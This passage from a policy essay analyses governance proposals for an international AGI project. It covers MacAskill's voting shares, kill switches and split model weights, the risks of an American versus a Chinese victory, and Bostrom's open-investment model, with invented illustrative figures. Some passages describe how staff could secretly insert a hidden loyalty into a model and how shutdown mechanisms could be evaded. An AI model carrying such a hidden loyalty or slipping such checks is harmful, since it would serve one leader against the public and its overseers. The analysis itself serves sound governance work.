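MacAskill is not very confident in the plan. He told Wiblin that there is a "huge tension" between the plan and his worries about concentrated power, and that his main claim is that it would be better than a project run by the American government alone. In a note to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he says he has become more hesitant, partly because he now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion would be fairly muted.

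### Who would control the joint project

Members would vote in proportion to their equity, which MacAskill divides as follows.

| Holder | Share of equity | Can it vote? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Reserved for all countries in good standing | 10% | Countries can, but the board admits only those with more than 1% of the investment |
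| For sale to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% | Only countries can |

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes this as "letting the US call the shots day to day". This is deliberate, because MacAskill thinks the United States would not join otherwise and that the arrangement would spare the project some bureaucracy.

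Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine). These decisions include choosing the company, releasing a model or its weights, changing the treaty, and setting limits on the document that sets out how the models should behave. Those limits should prevent the AI from being loyal to any one person or country.

A president who wanted the models to obey only the White House would therefore need at least five other founders to agree, which is an improvement on a national project. But enforcing the treaty is also a major decision, and the other members together have at most 48 percent of the votes, so the United States could block any attempt to enforce the treaty against itself.

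The test order would break the treaty, which would make it easier for an American court to rule against it. If Congress had approved the treaty or passed a law to carry it out, the order would go against the will of Congress, and presidents usually lose such cases. But somebody would have to learn of the order before a court could hear a case. The list of major decisions does not include hiring the project's director, choosing its staff or setting its secrecy rules. If the United States controlled those, only people who answered to the president might know about the order. The checks on everyday decisions would then be the same American checks that would probably fail against a secret order in a national project.

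MacAskill also proposes technical protections. Half the computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically feasible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock them.

These measures would make it harder for the United States to seize the project openly. They would protect less against the test order, because members can use a kill switch only if they know something is wrong. The staff also need usable weights to retrain a model, and could insert a hidden loyalty while doing so. MacAskill concedes that Washington might reject the kill switches. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those, but a president could then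 keep the American share running.

The non-voting shares create another problem. If companies bought all 23 percent of the equity on sale, only the other 77 percent would carry votes. The United States by itself would then hold 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5 percent, which is just over two thirds.

The United States has control if only voting shares count toward the two-thirds rule, but not if all equity counts. In the second case, the United States and the other eight founders have 67 percent between them, barely above the required 66.7. If the countries with reserved shares did not vote, almost every founder could block every major decision, because a stake of more than about a third of a percentage point would be enough.

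The rule that six founders must agree would limit the damage whichever way votes are counted, but MacAskill's draft treaty omits it and requires only two thirds of the votes. If companies bought enough shares and those shares were excluded from the count, a president could lawfully change whose instructions the models follow without any other country's consent.

A country considering joining should therefore insist on the founders' rule and on a clear definition of the two-thirds majority. It should also ask for a say in who becomes director and for its own engineers inside the project, with a right to inspect every training run. Otherwise it could veto only the changes that the president chose to announce.

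The arrangement would also be temporary. MacAskill wants members to agree on permanent rules within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first, because nobody yet knows how to govern the world after AGI. But a government that had run the project day to day for several years would enter those talks in a strong position. The other founders have more bargaining power now, while the project still needs their chips, money and researchers.

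### Would a Chinese victory be worse than an American one?

Anyone who favours a joint project has to decide how much extra risk of a Chinese victory to accept. Western writers on AI often assume that a Chinese victory would be worse, but some have questioned this.

Oscar Delaney, an Australian who works on international AI governance, examines the assumption in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (2025). He thinks that life under the Chinese Communist Party might be materially good, and that leaders who no longer feared rebellion might relax some of their repression, though entrenched dictatorships rarely have. His main concern is moral progress, because open societies are better at taking new ideas seriously and a government with permanent control could lock in its present values.

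Delaney also expects a Chinese lead to make AI less safe. Fewer people in China work on keeping superintelligence under control. Because the United States is ahead now, any Chinese lead would probably be narrow, and both countries would be racing. He concludes that an American lead is better, but is quite uncertain how much better.

Kevin Xia asked Delaney whether the United States would remain a liberal democracy once it had AGI. Delaney agreed that AI could make democratic decline worse, but answered that a democracy at risk of decline is better than a state that is already autocratic. In his view, power in China is so concentrated that the question is what its leaders would do with AGI, not whether one of them could take control of it.

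Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, was torn but thought he might slightly prefer a Chinese victory, despite his family's history with the Party. He pointed out that the West has more of the philosophies Delaney admires, but also more people who believe that some behaviour deserves eternal punishment. Superintelligence might allow such people to inflict it.

David Althaus later replied with a survey of more than 1,000 people, in which 16 to 19 percent of the Chinese respondents consistently endorsed extreme and eternal punishment, compared with 10 to 14 percent of the Americans. Wei Dai suspected that the Chinese respondents had answered less carefully. An online survey on such an abstract subject is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that a Chinese victory would be safer in this respect.

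His more serious concern is that the Western model of government may not survive AGI, wherever AGI is built. That is a better reason to build safeguards into an American project early than to be indifferent about who wins, because China has no independent body that could run those safeguards.

Peter McCluskey argues in *Beating China to ASI* (2025) that if one person ends up in control of superintelligence, the result will depend mainly on that person's character. He thinks leaders within each country differ more than the United States and China do. He may be right about what happens once one person has control, but the countries still differ in how likely that is to happen.

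*Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (2025), by a writer who is neither American nor Chinese, asks for reasons to prefer the United States. Several people cited US courts, press and elections, which give Americans repeated chances to change course. Another thought that China would share the wealth from AGI more equally. One person objected to the choice itself, saying that the usual question is whether China gets AGI three to six months after the United States or six to twelve months after.

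People in other countries may care less about who rules China or the United States than about whether the winner threatens them. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* makes this argument, and says that what matters is whether a country is aggressive, not whether it is autocratic. The United States is not obviously less aggressive than China, since it began a war against Iran in 2026. But capture matters to foreigners too, because a leader nobody at home can restrain can start a war more easily and is harder to stop.

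AI companies have also argued for an American lead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls a lead by the Chinese Communist Party one of the greatest threats to a successful transition to advanced AI, mainly because AI could replace the people authoritarian governments rely on for surveillance and repression. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since the tighter export controls it recommends would hold back its Chinese competitors. The argument about replacing people also applies to an elected leader who wants to escape restraint. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts part of this. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he wants democracies to avoid uses of AI that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

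On balance, a Chinese victory would carry a higher risk of capture than an American one, at least in the first years. It is much less clear how much worse a captured Chinese project would be than a captured American one.

### Adding up the risks

The risk of leaving AGI to national projects is the sum, over all the states that might win, of the chance that each one wins multiplied by the chance that its leader then captures the project:

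**Total risk = sum of (chance of winning × chance of capture)**

The chance of capture depends on whether a leader tries and whether anyone stops the attempt. For example, if a president had a 20 percent chance of giving the test order, and the order had an 85 percent chance of going unstopped, the risk of capture would be 17 percent.

Here are some invented figures:

| Winner | Chance of winning | Chance of capture | Contribution to the total |
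|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 20% | 0.15 |
| China | 20% | 80% | 0.16 |
| United Kingdom or an EU state | 5% | 15% | 0.0075 |
| Total | 100% | | About 0.32 |

Although China is much less likely to win in this example, it contributes slightly more than the United States to the total.

Suppose the democracies run a joint project with a 15 percent risk of capture. If China stays outside and still has a 20 percent chance of winning, the total risk of capture is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.28, which makes the joint project somewhat safer.

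If the joint project is slower and China's chance of winning rises to 30 percent, the total is 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.8, or about 0.35, which makes the joint project worse than separate national ones. The two options are equal when China's chance is about 26 percent, so this joint project is better only if it adds less than six percentage points to China's chance.

An international project might also reduce China's chance of winning. Forethought expects members could pool their resources, pay for much larger training runs and keep chipmaking equipment from countries that refused to cooperate. If China's chance fell to 15 percent, the total would be about 0.25.

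Better American checks change the comparison. If the risk of capture in the United States were 10 percent, the total for national projects would be about 0.24. A joint project with a 15 percent risk would be worse even if it lost no time:

| Arrangement | China's chance of winning | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| National projects, 20% capture risk in the United States | 20% | 0.32 |
| National projects, 10% capture risk in the United States | 20% | 0.24 |
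| Joint project, 15% capture risk | 15% | 0.25 |
| Joint project, 15% capture risk | 20% | 0.28 |
| Joint project, 15% capture risk | 30% | 0.35 |

These totals treat capture by any leader as equally bad. Someone who agrees with Delaney might count a captured Chinese project as twice as bad as a captured American one. The joint project would then be worth having only if China's chance of winning stayed below about 23 percent. Someone closer to Wei Dai might count it as half as bad, which raises the limit to 35 percent. The moral dispute therefore affects how much delay to accept, but a joint project that causes no delay is better on either view.

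### How the comparison can go wrong

The calculation helps show which assumptions matter, but none of its figures are estimates. Nobody knows China's chance of winning to within six percentage points, so the limit of 26 percent cannot settle the question. If China's own risk of capture were 95 percent instead of 80, the limit would fall only to 25 percent, because the higher risk makes both options worse. The joint project's risk matters much more. If it were 10 percent instead of 15, the limit would rise to 31 percent.

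A joint project in which the United States held most of the votes, half the data centres and the right to run things day to day would inherit much of the American risk, so its own risk would depend on events in Washington and not stay fixed at 15 percent. If Congress halved the risk in the United States, the joint project would probably become safer too. With a 10 percent risk in the United States, the joint project breaks even when its own risk is also about 10 percent.

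A joint project could be riskier than a purely American one. It would end competition between companies, which now gives outside experts a reason to expose misconduct. A president who captured it would also control the combined resources of nine countries. The other members' vetoes and inspectors would have to offset both dangers.

Excluded countries would react as well. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that states would use cyberattacks, or even military strikes on data centres, to keep a rival from reaching superintelligence. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines their argument. A joint project between the United States and the main chipmaking countries could look more threatening to China than an American one, and China could respond in ways that raise its own chance of winning.

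Forethought recognises this danger and wants countries outside the project to benefit. Those that stopped training frontier models would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, a share of the equity, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. But the promise would be hard to trust because the United States could block its enforcement.

### The answer for each winner

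If the United States is going to win, a joint project is better than a secret national one, provided it causes little delay and the other founders have a real veto over whom the models obey. Under MacAskill's current draft treaty, the advantage would be small and could disappear. Congress could provide some of the same protection by giving independent inspectors the power to block training runs. The two approaches work well together, since foreign engineers would have no reason to fear dismissal by the president and American inspectors could enforce their findings in court.

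A joint project would have a much greater advantage if China were going to win, because almost nobody in China could stop its leader. But a Chinese leader who expected to win would have little reason to give other countries a veto. A project made up only of democracies would not restrain him, so it would help only if it made a Chinese victory less likely. Speed therefore matters more in this case than in any other.

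A British victory would be different because the House of Commons can replace a prime minister and reverse an order, whereas the United States would make the everyday decisions in MacAskill's project. If Britain could win alone, a national project with independent inspectors would probably be at least as safe as a joint one that the United States controlled. But Britain is very unlikely to win alone, so its realistic alternative to joining is to watch an American project from outside. It should therefore join, and press for stronger vetoes before it signs.

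Germany would give up even more by accepting an American majority, because its own checks are the strongest of the five countries. It also has more to bargain with, since the project would need its part of the chip supply chain. MacAskill suggests that the other democracies agree on their terms before approaching Washington. They could also threaten to build their own "Airbus for AGI", named after the European aircraft maker. A European project with no majority member would fit his argument about the median leader much better than his own plan does, but it would start far behind.

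France has the most to gain of any European country from sharing control, because its president would probably run a national project much as presidents run the nuclear force. France would not be a founder under MacAskill's plan. It could buy votes, but it would not count towards the six founders who must approve a major decision, and it would have no access to the kill switches.

### If China joined

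MacAskill wants to invite China as a non-founding member. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make it easier for Beijing to accept. Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10^27 computing operations, and inspectors would check that members were not building AI that could do AI research.

If China joined and kept to these rules, there would be only one project, and the total risk would be that project's risk of capture. With the figures above, the total risk is 28 percent if China stays outside and has a 20 percent chance of winning, so Chinese membership would be worthwhile as long as the single project's risk stayed below 28 percent.

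China could cancel the benefit of its membership by cheating and secretly keeping its own project. Suppose that Chinese membership raised the joint project's risk of capture to 20 percent. If the secret project had more than about a 13 percent chance of winning, the world would be worse off than if China had never joined. Members would therefore need a reliable way to detect large training runs in China before giving it access to anything valuable.

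China's votes could also be dangerous. If China bought 15 of the 23 percent on sale, it and the United States would together hold 67 percent. Under the draft treaty, an American president and a Chinese leader could then change whom the models obey without anyone else's agreement. The founders' rule would prevent this, because China would not be a founder and the president would still need five other founders. Chinese membership makes sense only with that rule.

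### Open investment as an alternative

Governments could also leave AGI to companies and spread the ownership. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies build it under government regulation and sell shares to people and governments worldwide, including rivals. A single country might own up to 20 percent. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies, and data centres in several countries would make that promise harder to break.

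Bostrom thinks this would reduce the danger of concentrated power because the company and the government could each refuse a plan. It could also start quickly, since it uses existing company law and private money, while a treaty would take time to negotiate. He also argues that it would be fairer. A project nationalised by the United States would exclude about 96 percent of the world's people from ownership, although share ownership is also very unequal.

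Under his technical safeguard, several countries would each hold a digital key and regularly send a signed message to the data centres, which would keep running only while enough messages arrived. Shutting the project down would require two thirds of the countries to act together.

The share structure needs as much care as MacAskill's voting rules. Bostrom suggests, purely as an illustration, that some shares carry one vote each and others 1,000. If one share in every thousand carried 1,000 votes, a chief executive or a government that held all of those shares would have a majority of the votes with 0.1 percent of the company. They could then control the project even if millions of people owned the rest.

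How well this model works depends on which country wins, as it does for a joint project. In the United States, foreign owners could raise the alarm, but the government could still punish the company for refusing its terms, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. In Britain, the company would be safe only until Parliament chose to take control of it. In Germany, the courts could protect the owners even against a statute. In China, foreign shareholders would provide almost no check, because the Party can direct a company's managers whoever owns the shares.
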